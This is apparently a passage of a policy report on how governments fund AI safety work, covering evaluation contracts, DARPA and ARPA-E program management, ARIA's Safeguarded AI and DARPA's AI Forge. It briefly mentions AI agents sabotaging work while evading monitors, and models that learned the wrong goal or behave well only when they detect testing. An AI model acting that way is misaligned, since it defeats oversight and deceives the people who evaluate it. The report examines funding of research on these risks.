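| Developing good practice in measuring AI systems | National Physical Laboratory | £10.5 million | Direct award |
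| Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million | 18 |
| Administering a fund for outside evaluations | Smarter Society | £2.3 million | |
| Tests of hacking skills and of safeguards on AI agents | Gray Swan | £440,000 | |
| Monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure | RAND Europe | £349,000 | |
| Mapping ways around models' safeguards | Faculty | £299,000 | |
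| Review of methods for assessing risk | SaferAI | £64,000 | 1 |

In September 2023 and January 2024, the British government also made direct awards to the AI company Faculty (£487,325) and the San Francisco research group FutureHouse (£235,084). Find a Tender lists technical reasons for choosing a single supplier in both cases. The nine contracts total about £19.7 million, of which 57% was awarded without competition. The National Physical Laboratory's four-year contract accounts for more than nine-tenths of that 57%.

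The notice for the Smarter Society contract lists only the administrator, a problem it shares with the Pentagon's consortia. The sum looks too large for five months of administration, so it probably included money for the people who wrote the evaluations.

In the United States, CAISI buys evaluations. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, since the federal government began using "super intelligence" to mean AI. In August 2025 it chose five suppliers to test models' chemical and biological abilities: the research contractor Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). The agreement sets the terms in advance, and CAISI then orders work up to a ceiling of $3 million. SecureBio had received orders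 worth $331,800 by late 2025, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what a supplier earns.

A second US purchase, worth up to $2.1 million for tests of hacking skills, drew only two bids and went to Analygence, a small cybersecurity contractor, according to HigherGov (2025). The agency had restricted it to small businesses already on a list of approved cybersecurity suppliers, so specialist AI evaluators that weren't on the list could not bid. Britain also used a purchasing list for the Rethink Priorities contract but received 18 bids, so the breadth of the list seems to matter more than whether there is one.

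These ordinary purchases were not noticeably slower than other transactions. CAISI took 114 days from its first notice about the chemical and biological tests to the award. The EU took roughly 200 days from opening its tender to FAR.AI's announcement, about the same as the Defense Innovation Unit's average. These purchases are far smaller than most defense contracts, which probably helps. For a fixed-price test worth a few hundred thousand dollars, a government may not need special legal authority to reach new suppliers.

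Most suppliers are outside the frontier labs, as governments want testers to be, but the same few organizations are starting to work for several governments. SecureBio (2026) calls its EU work its second major government contract of this kind, after CAISI's, and SaferAI has worked for both Britain and the EU. A supplier that is new to one government may therefore already work for another.

Most of the contracts also pay for tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or knowledge of viruses, rather than tests of whether a model will deceive its users. The EU's loss-of-control lot comes closest to alignment.

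### When a test goes stale

The British institute's call for chemistry tests shows what a supplier typically has to deliver. Stotles' *AISI ChemBio* lists questions or tasks, rules for grading the answers, and scores from human experts for comparison. An official can easily check that these exist, but will find it much harder to tell whether they will still be useful next year.

A test can stop being useful when every new model gets nearly everything right, because the scores no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safer one. The questions may also leak into training data, or models may learn to recognize the test.

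As an invented example, suppose the best model would score 30% on a test when officials write its specification, and that this score rises by 4 points a month. The government takes four months to award the contract, and the supplier takes a year to write the test. By delivery, the best model scores 94%. The supplier has met every term and gets paid in full. It may have noticed the problem halfway through, but replacing the easy questions would have cost money without increasing its payment. Competition on price makes this worse, because a bidder who budgets for rewriting has to quote a higher price.

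Some of the contracts try to avoid this. The EU pays for new tools, along with tests on demand and regular briefings over three years, and the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice requires the tools to be private to the Commission. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it also stops outside researchers from finding mistakes in them. CAISI can order new work for up to five years if it uses all its options. Evaluators seem to want continuing work too, and SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes a move away from "one-off evaluations".

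Paying a supplier to maintain an evaluation gives it an advantage over competitors. After three years it has private questions, a panel of experts and officials' trust, all of which a challenger lacks. A government can reduce that advantage by owning the questions, expert scores and testing software, so that another team can take over. The EU's sixth lot could help if the AI Office lets outsiders use the software, because a virologist with a good idea for a test could then write it without hiring engineers.

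A buyer could also hold back part of the price and release it in installments each time the supplier refreshes the test, say every six months. Tying that payment to low scores would be a mistake, since a supplier can make any model fail by asking about trivia. The buyer needs someone on its own staff who can tell a hard question from a pointless one, and governments have trouble hiring such people.

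## Program managers: how the DARPA model works and what it has produced

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is the best-known funder that lets program managers decide which projects and researchers to fund. The United States created it in 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised the American military. *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (Piore, Colatat and Reynolds, 2015) reports that many people blamed this surprise on cautious science funding, particularly peer review. DARPA was therefore free from the start to choose projects without the approval of established scientists.

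ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, began funding research in 2009. It offers better evidence about the model because outside experts score its proposals, and its managers (called program directors) can ignore the scores.

### From an idea to a call for proposals

New DARPA program managers usually arrive with a specific technology in mind. They have only two levels of management above them, the office heads and the director, who recruit people whose ideas fit a broad agenda. DARPA hires outside the normal civil service rules, so it can pay more than most government agencies, though not always as much as companies. Managers stay four or five years on average. Joshua Elliott came from the University of Chicago in 2017 and left in 2023, according to Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. One of his programs used AI to digitize paper geological maps and find sites for mining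 critical minerals.

The manager then spends months, often a year or more, reading, visiting researchers and holding workshops to debate which approaches could work. This leads to the program's thesis, a claim that some new ability is within reach, with targets that would prove it if met.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, give the example of ARPA-E's 2010 program on batteries for electric cars. Batteries then cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour, and ARPA-E asked for designs that would cost $250 or less and store at least 200 watt-hours per kilogram. An alignment program's thesis might be that a monitor can catch an AI agent's sabotage even when the agent knows how the monitor works, with a target of catching nine in ten attempts.

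At DARPA, the program manager pitches an idea to a council of technical experts before any researchers apply to work on it. The council can only advise the director. Kling compares its review to an external audit in *Every program at DARPA is intensely technically scrutinized by the tech council*.

The next step is the call for proposals. In the 1960s and 1970s, managers often contacted researchers directly. Later rules made agencies publish a notice of any purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days for bids, according to the Good Science Project. Researchers the manager doesn't know can now apply, but people who attended the workshops have an advantage because they have heard the manager explain what the program needs. A funder that wants new entrants could publish notes from its workshops and invite people from outside the field.

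### Choosing and managing the teams

Most grant competitions fund proposals roughly in the order that reviewers rank them. At DARPA, the program manager picks the reviewers and then chooses the projects alone. At ARPA-E, applicants first send a short concept paper, and the agency encourages some of them to write a full proposal. Outside experts score the full proposals from 1 to 5, and applicants can reply to the criticism. The program director then recommends projects to the agency's director, who nearly always agrees.

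One reason to let a manager choose is that each reviewer sees only a few proposals and may not know that four of the best try nearly the same thing. The battery program spread $35 million over ten teams from companies, universities and national laboratories, and their approaches included new materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* describes DARPA managers setting competing technologies against each other and bringing together researchers who had no contact before.

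DARPA's contracts contain performance targets, which managers often set unrealistically high to focus debate on what the technology can do. Teams send frequent progress reports, receive visits, and have to attend meetings where they present their work and comment on other teams' work. Missing a target doesn't necessarily end a project. Academics told Piore and colleagues that DARPA's contract auditors understood the research surprisingly well and helped them explain their shortfalls.

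A manager can also change or stop a project. According to the National Academies, the law that created ARPA-E requires program directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) examines the agency's internal records and finds that directors changed projects often, especially the timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer early results than others that ended up the same size. This is probably because the directors had spotted the weaker projects, though a cut can also disrupt good work.

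On balance, ARPA-E's program directors added time and money to projects. Across 165 completed projects, the average length grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and the average award from $2.1 million to $2.4 million.

Being able to stop projects early should make it cheaper to try unknown teams. Suppose a funder gives ten newcomers $100,000 each for six months, then continues two of them with $1 million each. It spends $3 million, whereas ten full grants of $1.1 million would cost $11 million. Newcomers face more risk than large contractors, however, because a new group may have to close when a manager cancels its project, while a large contractor can move staff to another one.

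The last step is to hand the results to someone who will use them. DARPA's managers look for supporters in the armed forces from early on, and ARPA-E helps its teams find investors and customers.

### Who wins when one person chooses

A manager with this much discretion can seek out strangers and pair them with experienced teams, or can fund friends. Colatat (2015), in *An organizational perspective to funding science*, found some evidence of the first. Colatat interviewed 39 DARPA-funded scientists and program managers, then studied inventions that MIT researchers had reported to the university. Inventions with DARPA funding were at least 6 percentage points more likely to come from a new collaboration than similar inventions without it. Because all the inventions involved MIT researchers, the study is stronger evidence that DARPA mixes people within an elite group than that it brings in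 outsiders.

Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025), in *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, a preliminary paper, looked at the whole agency. They used freedom-of-information requests to get its payments from 2012 to 2019. Universities and nonprofits made up 40% of the records, private companies 39% and companies listed on the stock market 21%. Each group received roughly a third of the money. (The private group includes some large organizations, so 39% is not the share of small firms.)

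The table separates the 30 organizations that ranked among DARPA's top 20 recipients at some point in those years from everyone else.

| Recipients | Number | Amount, 2012–19 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies in the top group | 12 | $3.7 billion | 33% |
| Universities and nonprofit laboratories in the top group | 8 | $1.3 billion | 11% |
| Private companies in the top group | 10 | $0.9 billion | 8% |
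| Everyone else | More than 1,300 | $5.5 billion | 48% |

DARPA pays many organizations, but 30 of them got half the money. Raytheon BBN received $883 million, and MIT, the largest university recipient, received $395 million. In three-quarters of the records, the recipient had worked on an earlier DARPA project.

Recipients also got about 28% more money per project each year if a manager had previously worked or studied there than if they had no such tie. This could be favoritism, or the managers could know which of their old colleagues are good. Ebrahimi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because recipients with ties later applied for more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often, even after the researchers allowed for earlier patents and DARPA funding. The same organizations also had no such advantage on projects they were already running before the tie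 existed.

That is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers counted all the patents a recipient applied for in the project's industry, and many of those may have been unrelated to DARPA. The ties also mattered most for private companies and brought no clear advantage to the very largest recipients.

Even if the managers judged their former colleagues correctly, other organizations were less likely to be judged by someone who knew them. In alignment, a few labs and nonprofits employ most of the specialists, so managers hired from those places would know a lot about the same people and very little about anyone else. An agency running several programs could hire one manager from another field, such as cryptography or aircraft safety, whose former colleagues would be new to alignment.

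When an ARPA-E program director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, a different director handles its review and manages the project if it is funded. Other funders could copy this simple safeguard.

### What the reviewers would have chosen

ARPA-E collects review scores, so Goldstein and Kearney (2024) could compare the projects its program directors funded with those that a ranking by average score would have selected. They had scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. If a program funded ten projects, they counted how many of those were outside the ten with the highest scores. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been funded under a strict ranking.

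One extra point in the average reviewer score made a proposal about 19 percentage points more likely to win. But the directors also liked proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, and didn't seem to mind if another reviewer disliked the proposal. Among proposals with the same average score, those on which reviewers disagreed were more likely to win, although this result weakened when the researchers dropped proposals with only one or two reviews.

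Reviewers' scores for applicants' qualifications had little or no relationship to who won. This is encouraging for newcomers, since the directors seem to have cared mainly about the idea. But new teams may still have won less often than established ones. Among startups that applied in 2010, 56% of the winners had already raised venture capital, compared with 18% of a group of promising losers. The directors may have treated venture funding as a sign of quality, or the firms that had it may have had better ideas.

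Directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative". If one reviewer in three used the word, the proposal's chances of selection were about 13 percentage points higher, after controlling for its average score. The researchers tested 15 words, so this result could be due to chance, but it fits the agency's aim of funding unusual ideas.

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had led to a publication, a patent application or signs of commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but projects with a particularly low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

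With only 165 projects, the study could have missed a sizable difference. For publications, the estimate is that low-scoring projects were 5.5 points less likely to produce one, but the true gap could plausibly be 20 points in that direction or 10 points in the other. The researchers also couldn't see what would have happened to the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, which is the comparison that matters most. (Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.)

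A grant program that can't hire managers of this kind could still use the result by reserving a few awards for proposals that one reviewer scored very highly and the others did not. An MIT professor who had sat on NSF panels told Piore and colleagues that panels could pick risky projects if the agency asked them to. If so, some of the conservatism blamed on peer review comes from the instructions reviewers get.

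### Patents, companies and money

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows 25 startups that won awards in 2010 and compares them with other clean-energy startups founded between 2005 and 2010, in a dataset of 1,287 firms. The comparison accounts for each firm's age, line of business, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. The study also looks separately at startups whose proposals ARPA-E had rejected but publicly described as promising.

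| Outcome | ARPA-E winners, compared with similar startups | Promising losers, compared with similar startups |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–14 | About twice as many | No clear difference |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–17 | No clear difference | About a tenth as much |
| Bought by another company or listed on the stock market | No clear difference | Less likely |
| Still in business in 2019, or bought or listed | No clear difference | Less likely |

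The extra patents may come from ARPA-E's help or from its skill in picking inventive firms, and the study can't separate the two. Money alone probably doesn't explain them, because startups that won awards from the Energy Department's renewable energy office, which managed its projects less actively, did not patent more than similar firms. ARPA-E's directors can change or end an award, so they may simply have persuaded firms to file more patents.

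The business results are disappointing, but there were too few startups to be sure. The true effect on venture capital could be anything from a 30% reduction to a fivefold increase. The Energy Department's small-business awards did raise firms' chances of getting venture capital, as the earlier section on those contracts described, but that study had many more firms and a clear cutoff. The 25 startups were fewer than half of the 60 awardees in ARPA-E's first group, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*. The comparison leaves out companies that later grew out of ARPA-E's university projects.

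The subjects ARPA-E chose are a better argument for program managers. Nine of the 25 ARPA-E startups (36%) worked on energy storage, compared with 6% of all the clean-energy startups in the data. Only one worked on solar panels, though a fifth of all the startups did. ARPA-E tries to fund work that other funders overlook, and DARPA repeatedly asks in internal reviews why it, rather than a company or another agency, should fund a program.

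The best figures on DARPA's own output come from a study by Piore and colleagues, which linked MIT's research awards from 1997 to 2008 with the patents and companies that followed.

| Funder | Average award | Awards that led to a patent | Funding per patent | Funding per startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $2.1 million | 12.9% | $7.1 million | $55 million |
| National Science Foundation | $0.6 million | 3.0% | $6.5 million | $84 million |
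| National Institutes of Health | $1.5 million | 3.1% | $21.9 million | $283 million |

A DARPA award was four times as likely as an NSF award to lead to a patent, but it was also nearly four times as large. The NSF did slightly better on patents per dollar, although Piore and colleagues call DARPA the best performer on every measure. DARPA did better on startups, but the two agencies had only 20 each.

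### Famous successes and forgotten failures

DARPA's reputation rests on inventions such as the internet, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft. An agency that has funded research since 1958 was bound to have some successes, and people remember those better than the failures. The most extensive evaluation, a three-volume study, covers most of the famous successes, and its projects were chosen largely because enough information about them was available. It leaves out projects that DARPA abandoned or, as often happens, merged into something quite different. When Piore and colleagues asked DARPA for data that would have allowed a fairer test, the agency refused, arguing that the right measure was its contribution to the armed forces, which is very hard to define.

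Defenders reply that a funder of long shots shouldn't be judged by its average project, because one success like the internet could make up for thousands of failures. That may be right, but it makes the model almost impossible to test. Suppose 1% of ordinary projects lead to a breakthrough and good managers can double that to 2%. Among 165 projects, the expected number of breakthroughs would rise from fewer than two to about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

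DARPA's successes may also owe a lot to its contractors. Good Science Project's *A Scrappy Complement to FROs* argues that DARPA's early work on self-driving vehicles, the internet and stealth aircraft depended on exceptional contractors who were eager for new problems and shared the agency's aims. If so, another government could copy DARPA's rules and still fail because it lacks such contractors. Finding them is part of the program manager's job, but a field as small as alignment may not have enough suitable teams, so a program may have to spend its first year or two helping new ones form.

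### Someone to use the results

Nearly everyone Piore and colleagues interviewed said that DARPA's military mission was essential to its success. The researchers found this puzzling, since much of the agency's work is far from any use in war. But the armed forces give managers a reason to prefer one project over another, and they can buy what works. ARPA-E has no such customer, since buying electric cars isn't the Energy Department's job. That could explain why its startups had more patents but no more success in business, though so could the small sample.

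Goldstein told the University of Cambridge that there was no evidence the DARPA model would work well for funding science in general. Alignment has a clearer mission than general science but often lacks a buyer. Government AI institutes could partly fill that role. Before launching a program on monitors for AI agents, a manager could get Britain's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart to agree to test the best monitors. For a new theory of how to keep models honest, the likely users are a few safety teams at frontier labs, so a manager would need to talk to them early without letting them choose the research questions.

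### Finding the managers

The model relies heavily on one person's judgment. If the manager of a $35 million program has the wrong thesis, ten teams may spend three years on it. An agency can reduce this risk by running several programs with different theses, but then it needs several good managers.

Few people in alignment could do a program manager's job, and most of them could earn more at a lab. But the DARPA model needs fewer of them than the Alignment Project did, which gave each of 101 shortlisted applicants a staff sponsor. Because the job has a fixed term, governments can also borrow people from other employers. About half of the NSF's managers are on short contracts, on leave from universities that often keep paying their salaries. All of the former DARPA managers whom Piore and colleagues interviewed remembered the job as a high point of their careers. Britain and the United States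 are already trying versions of the model for AI safety, with the Safeguarded AI and AI Forge programs.

DARPA's program managers serve short terms, so the agency relies on consulting firms that have worked with it for years. These firms train new managers, advise them on their programs and do some of the technical work, and some of their staff used to be DARPA managers or researchers. Piore and colleagues therefore suspect that much of the flexibility DARPA is known for is an illusion. Governments that copy DARPA may overlook the need for such advisers. In alignment, the advisers would probably come from the organizations that already win most of the grants.

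The first acting head of ARPA-H, the US agency that applies the model to health, worried about creating a "cargo cult" with DARPA's outward features but none of what makes it work. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, the former acting head's article in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for agencies to test predictions about why the model succeeds, which requires understanding their failures. ARPA-E already keeps its reviewers' scores, but for such a test it would also have to track what happened to the highly rated proposals that its directors turned down.

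## Safeguarded AI and AI Forge: two managed programs for AI safety

Britain's Safeguarded AI and America's AI Forge both borrow from the DARPA model, but they give control to very different people. One program manager wrote the agenda for Safeguarded AI, and he and his bosses cancelled its biggest award after only a couple of conversations. At AI Forge, frontier labs and government officials agreed on the agenda at a workshop, and a council picks the projects.

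### Proof instead of testing

Safeguarded AI is a program of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund research that could lead to technological breakthroughs. ARIA has backed it with £59 million (about $79 million), more than twice the budget of the Alignment Project. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had worked at Twitter, was Safeguarded AI's first program manager, a job ARIA calls Programme Director.

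Most evaluations run an AI system many times and count the failures, so they miss any failure nobody thought to test for. The Safeguarded AI program set out to prove mathematically that a system stays within agreed limits. ARIA's April call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), describes a "gatekeeper" that checks a powerful AI system's output before anyone uses it.

Take a controller for a power grid. Engineers first work with an AI assistant to write a mathematical model of the grid, including how uncertain they are about each part of it. They also write a safety specification, which might be

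P(blackout with the new controller) ≤ P(blackout if the controller does nothing) + *ε*,

where *ε* is a small number that the grid's operators choose. A very capable AI system, cut off from the outside world, then designs the controller along with a proof certificate, a mathematical object showing that the controller meets the specification. A small program that people trust checks the certificate. Finding a certificate can be extremely hard, but checking one is much cheaper, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares the real grid with the model, and a simpler backup controller takes over if something looks wrong.

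The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the engineers leave wildfires out of the model, the proof doesn't cover what happens to the grid in a wildfire. The approach also works better for machines that follow known equations than for chatbots, because nobody knows how to write an equation for whether a chatbot's advice will harm the person who takes it.

The program originally had three technical areas. The first was tooling, the languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. The second, machine learning, would adapt frontier models to do the work in the grid example. The third was applications in fields such as energy, transport and clinical trials.

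### Mathematicians and independent researchers

ARIA's list of *Safeguarded AI* recipients includes 22 projects on the theory behind the tools. Universities lead 16 of them, including three at Oxford, two at University College London, two at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia and one at the University of Pisa. Of the other six, two went to independent researchers, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, and four to small organizations: Topos Research UK, Hashberg Ltd, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification and the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience.

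Most of these people look new to AI safety. Their project titles include terms like "string diagrams" and "Petri nets", which come from mathematics and computer science, and only one, Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", sounds like an established alignment agenda. Narrow topics favor people who already work on them. In the Air Force's experience, those seem to have been incumbents, but ARIA asked for mathematical skills that few alignment groups have, so its call reached people those groups would not have thought of.

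Seven of the 22 projects had closed, including three of the six outside universities. They may simply have finished.

ARIA (2025) planned to spend £14.2 million on the software and its interfaces, funding three to six teams for 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. It set aside another £3.4 million for economists, lawyers and political scientists to work on questions such as who decides how much risk is acceptable.

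### The £18 million award

ARIA had planned to fund the machine-learning area with a single £18 million grant. It thought the technology would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it wanted one nonprofit to do all the work under tight security, with a board whose only duty was to serve humanity. Companies and universities couldn't host the work themselves because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security, but they could set up a separate nonprofit that would. People who wanted to found a new organization could also apply.

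ARIA knew it was asking for a lot, so it paid some applicants to write their proposals. In April 2025 it offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, or £200,000 each if five teams split it equally. Each team would have one or two people working for three and a half months. A team that missed the deadline could send a shorter proposal and, if it was good enough, discuss its plans with the program's staff.

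The full competition opened on June 25 to everyone, whether or not ARIA had paid them to prepare. In the June call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked for applications of 30 to 50 pages, with up to 40 on the organization and only 10 on the research. Applicants also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders if they won. ARIA hoped for letters from future employees promising to join. The deadline was October 1, and ARIA planned to tell applicants the result on November 17.

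The invitation to new founders was sincere, but the pledge was hard to meet for anyone who didn't already know rich donors. A frontier lab setting up an affiliate could have covered the £3.6 million itself.

Nobody won the £18 million award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 28, 2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed the same thing. He now expected the frontier labs to develop many of the abilities that the award would have paid for, so it would now add little to what they would do anyway.

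Around the time of the deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and his own technical specialist, Nora Ammann, that he would more likely than not pick no one. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized this was an option. They called ARIA's chief executive, who agreed.

### Was it worth stopping?

An ordinary grant program would probably have finished the review, and might well have made the award because the money was in the budget. A team would then have spent two years building something that commercial models could soon do anyway. Dalrymple's forecast has held up so far. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new program thesis from May 2026, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

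The cost to applicants was small by comparison. If ten teams applied and each had two people working for three and a half months, that adds up to 5.8 years of work, or about £580,000 at the £100,000 a year assumed earlier. ARIA had paid for about half of it, so the unfunded teams would have lost roughly £290,000, or 1.6% of the award. Nine of the ten would have missed out even if ARIA had chosen a winner, and ARIA had warned in April that it might fund nobody.

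But new entrants probably lost the most. A founder who had asked donors for millions and colleagues to promise to quit their jobs can't easily ask again, while a company that proposed an affiliate still has its business. People who watched this happen may also hesitate to apply to the next ARIA call.

ARIA could have lowered these costs without slowing down. It asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on their proposed tasks, and to predict how much ordinary AI progress would improve the results. ARIA could have run such tests itself in the spring and published a score at which it would cancel the competition. It could also have promised to pay serious applicants if it stopped early. Paying £50,000 to each of five unfunded teams would have cost £250,000.

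ARIA was arguably wrong to cancel, because better commercial models do not provide an independent, secure nonprofit with a duty to the public, which was half of what ARIA wanted to buy. The program now relies more on the frontier labs, whose models will do the work with ARIA's tools. Dalrymple hopes the labs will also use the tools to train their next models, since a proof checker is much harder to fool than ordinary software tests.

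The £18 million award could have created a new organization, but ARIA moved it to tooling. ARIA's archive of past calls lists no new tooling competition after the cancellation, so the money probably went mostly to teams it was already funding.

### From power grids to secure software

ARIA later cancelled a second competition, which would have paid some of the application teams to turn their prototypes into products. One of those teams, led by the startup HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA let the existing projects run to their planned end and said it might extend a few of the best.

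According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page, the original plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case gatekeepers would have offered a safe way to use it. Companies released such models anyway, and Ammann adds that countries had become less likely to agree soon on requiring gatekeepers. The program has therefore turned to making society harder to harm.

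By May 2026, Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as program manager, and Dalrymple had stayed on as a technical adviser. The program now covers tooling and applications, starting with cybersecurity. AI is making attacks easier, and a mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of software flaws. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, had earlier led a DARPA program that tested this idea. Its software had proven security properties and withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But the proofs took people a great deal of work, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

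ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program has awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, an average of £2.75 million each. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android phones. A further call accepts applications on a rolling basis. The program's funding page says that companies, universities and nonprofits can apply alone or together, and a website helps applicants find partners with skills they lack. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks what they build.

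The rolling call should be easier for newcomers than the £18 million competition was. ARIA reviews proposals every three months, so applicants who aren't ready for one round can apply in the next. ARIA can still pause the call, close it early or make no awards.

The published budgets are not quite consistent. The £14.2 million for software, £3.4 million for social science, £1 million for proposal writing, £18 million moved to tooling and £22 million for cybersecurity total £58.6 million. That leaves almost nothing for the 22 theory projects and the early application teams, so some of these sums must overlap or have shrunk.

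Most of the new work is software security rather than alignment. A formally verified firewall protects a power station from a hostile AI system, but does not make that system act as its users intend. The work on tools that help people follow and correct fast-moving AI research is closer to alignment. The program's success partly depends on whether frontier models stay reasonably steerable through 2030, which Ammann lists as an open question.

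### AI Forge and its fifteen challenges

DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge on June 1, 2026, working with CAISI, the government's AI testing center. It pays universities for research that would make AI reliable enough for the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House had asked for such a program in its AI Action Plan.

The program has three research areas, each with five challenges:

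| Research area | What it aims to do | One of its challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Help people understand why an AI system behaves as it does | Find the cause of a failure that appears only after many steps, without seeing inside the model |
| Control | Keep AI systems within the limits people set, and correct them when they stray | Design tests that predict how an AI agent will behave in real use |
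| Adversarial robustness | Keep AI systems working when someone attacks them | Make models resilient to training data that an attacker has tampered with |

These are closer to alignment than most of Safeguarded AI's current work. *AI Forge*, the DARPA report that sets out the challenges, describes systems that learned the wrong goal in training or behave well only because they detect that they are being tested.

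The 15 challenges came out of a workshop in January 2026. Attendees included eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA's account of the workshop doesn't mention universities, although only universities can win the awards.

DARPA had a good reason to invite the companies, since it wants to fund problems they neglect for lack of quick profit, and they know best what they aren't working on. But the companies also have their own interests. DARPA tells them that joining will bring more credibility in national security, a chance to help shape how people check AI systems, and the "brainpower" of top university researchers. Kraprayoon's proposed consortium would have offered them a similar bargain.

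Companies are unlikely to suggest research that might embarrass them, such as a study of how they decide when a model is safe to release. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. It could invite academics and independent evaluators to take part in the next revision, or reserve one challenge in each area for problems that no company proposed.

### From abstract to award

DARPA began by asking universities what they could do. Its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave them three weeks to reply. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, with approval from a vice president for research or someone of similar rank. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office, for example, collected contributions from across the campus, according to the university's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. DARPA told universities that representatives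 of frontier companies might read the responses.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers AI Forge. *About AI Forge*, a page on the website that the software company GovSignals runs for the program, describes the process. Riverside Research sends the call to universities that have joined the AI Forge forum, and each university can answer with a five-page abstract. A Governing Council chooses which teams will present at a pitch day and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university, and the team has 12 months to do the research and demonstrate the results to the council.

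The council has a lot of power, but GovSignals doesn't list its members. The site names 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the launch statement, says that universities, companies and government representatives will together "fund, guide, and manage" the projects, so it is unclear whether a frontier lab could vote on a proposal to study its own models. Publishing the council's membership and its rules on conflicts of interest would settle this.

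### Who can get in

Only American universities and military academies can apply to AI Forge. This excludes nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, as well as companies, independent researchers and foreign universities. A company or consultant can join a university's team if Riverside Research approves, so a nonprofit may be able to take part as a subcontractor. Federally funded research centers and national laboratories can't take part at all. The rule would be an effective way to avoid funding groups that have already won philanthropic grants, but it also turns away some of the people with the most experience.

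Each university can submit only one abstract per round, on one challenge. This helps smaller universities most, since Berkeley may have dozens of professors with good ideas but gets the same number of entries as the University of North Georgia. The rule also limits how much time applicants waste. If each of the 129 participating universities spent 72 hours on an abstract (the German estimate for a short proposal), they would use about six years of work in total, compared with 36 years for the 800 applicants in the earlier example.

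But the competition may move inside the university. Each abstract needs a letter of endorsement from the administration, and a vice president choosing between two professors may well back the more famous one. If several abstracts arrive from the same university, only the first one that follows the rules counts, which rewards speed. A professor who loses out can still join another university's team as a co-leader, because that doesn't use up either university's entry.

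Lead researchers and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Permanent residents must also fill in extra forms and upload two identity documents. Someone on a work visa can be the technical lead but can't present the idea on pitch day, because only leaders and co-leaders may present. The citizenship and residency requirement probably excludes more promising newcomers than any other rule, since many young AI researchers in the United States are on visas. The Alignment Project accepted applicants from anywhere in the world.

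The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads. DARPA had earlier mentioned a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more, so later rounds may differ. If a university added 50% to direct costs for overheads, $1 million would be left for research. That is a lot to spend in one year. A group with several postdocs can start at once, but a new group may need months to hire. The budget can also pay someone to teach a professor's classes, which matters at universities where professors teach a lot. The program covers cloud computing and access to frontier models separately, so a university without its own computing cluster can compete.

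Teams are expected to release their work under open-source licenses. GovSignals recommends Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work, and DARPA told universities that wouldn't share their intellectual property not to respond. The rule will put off researchers who want to build a company on exclusive rights, and partners who bring secret software. But it lets people who can't apply, including foreign researchers and the excluded nonprofits, use the results for free, and frontier labs can do the same.

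### 129 universities and no announced winners

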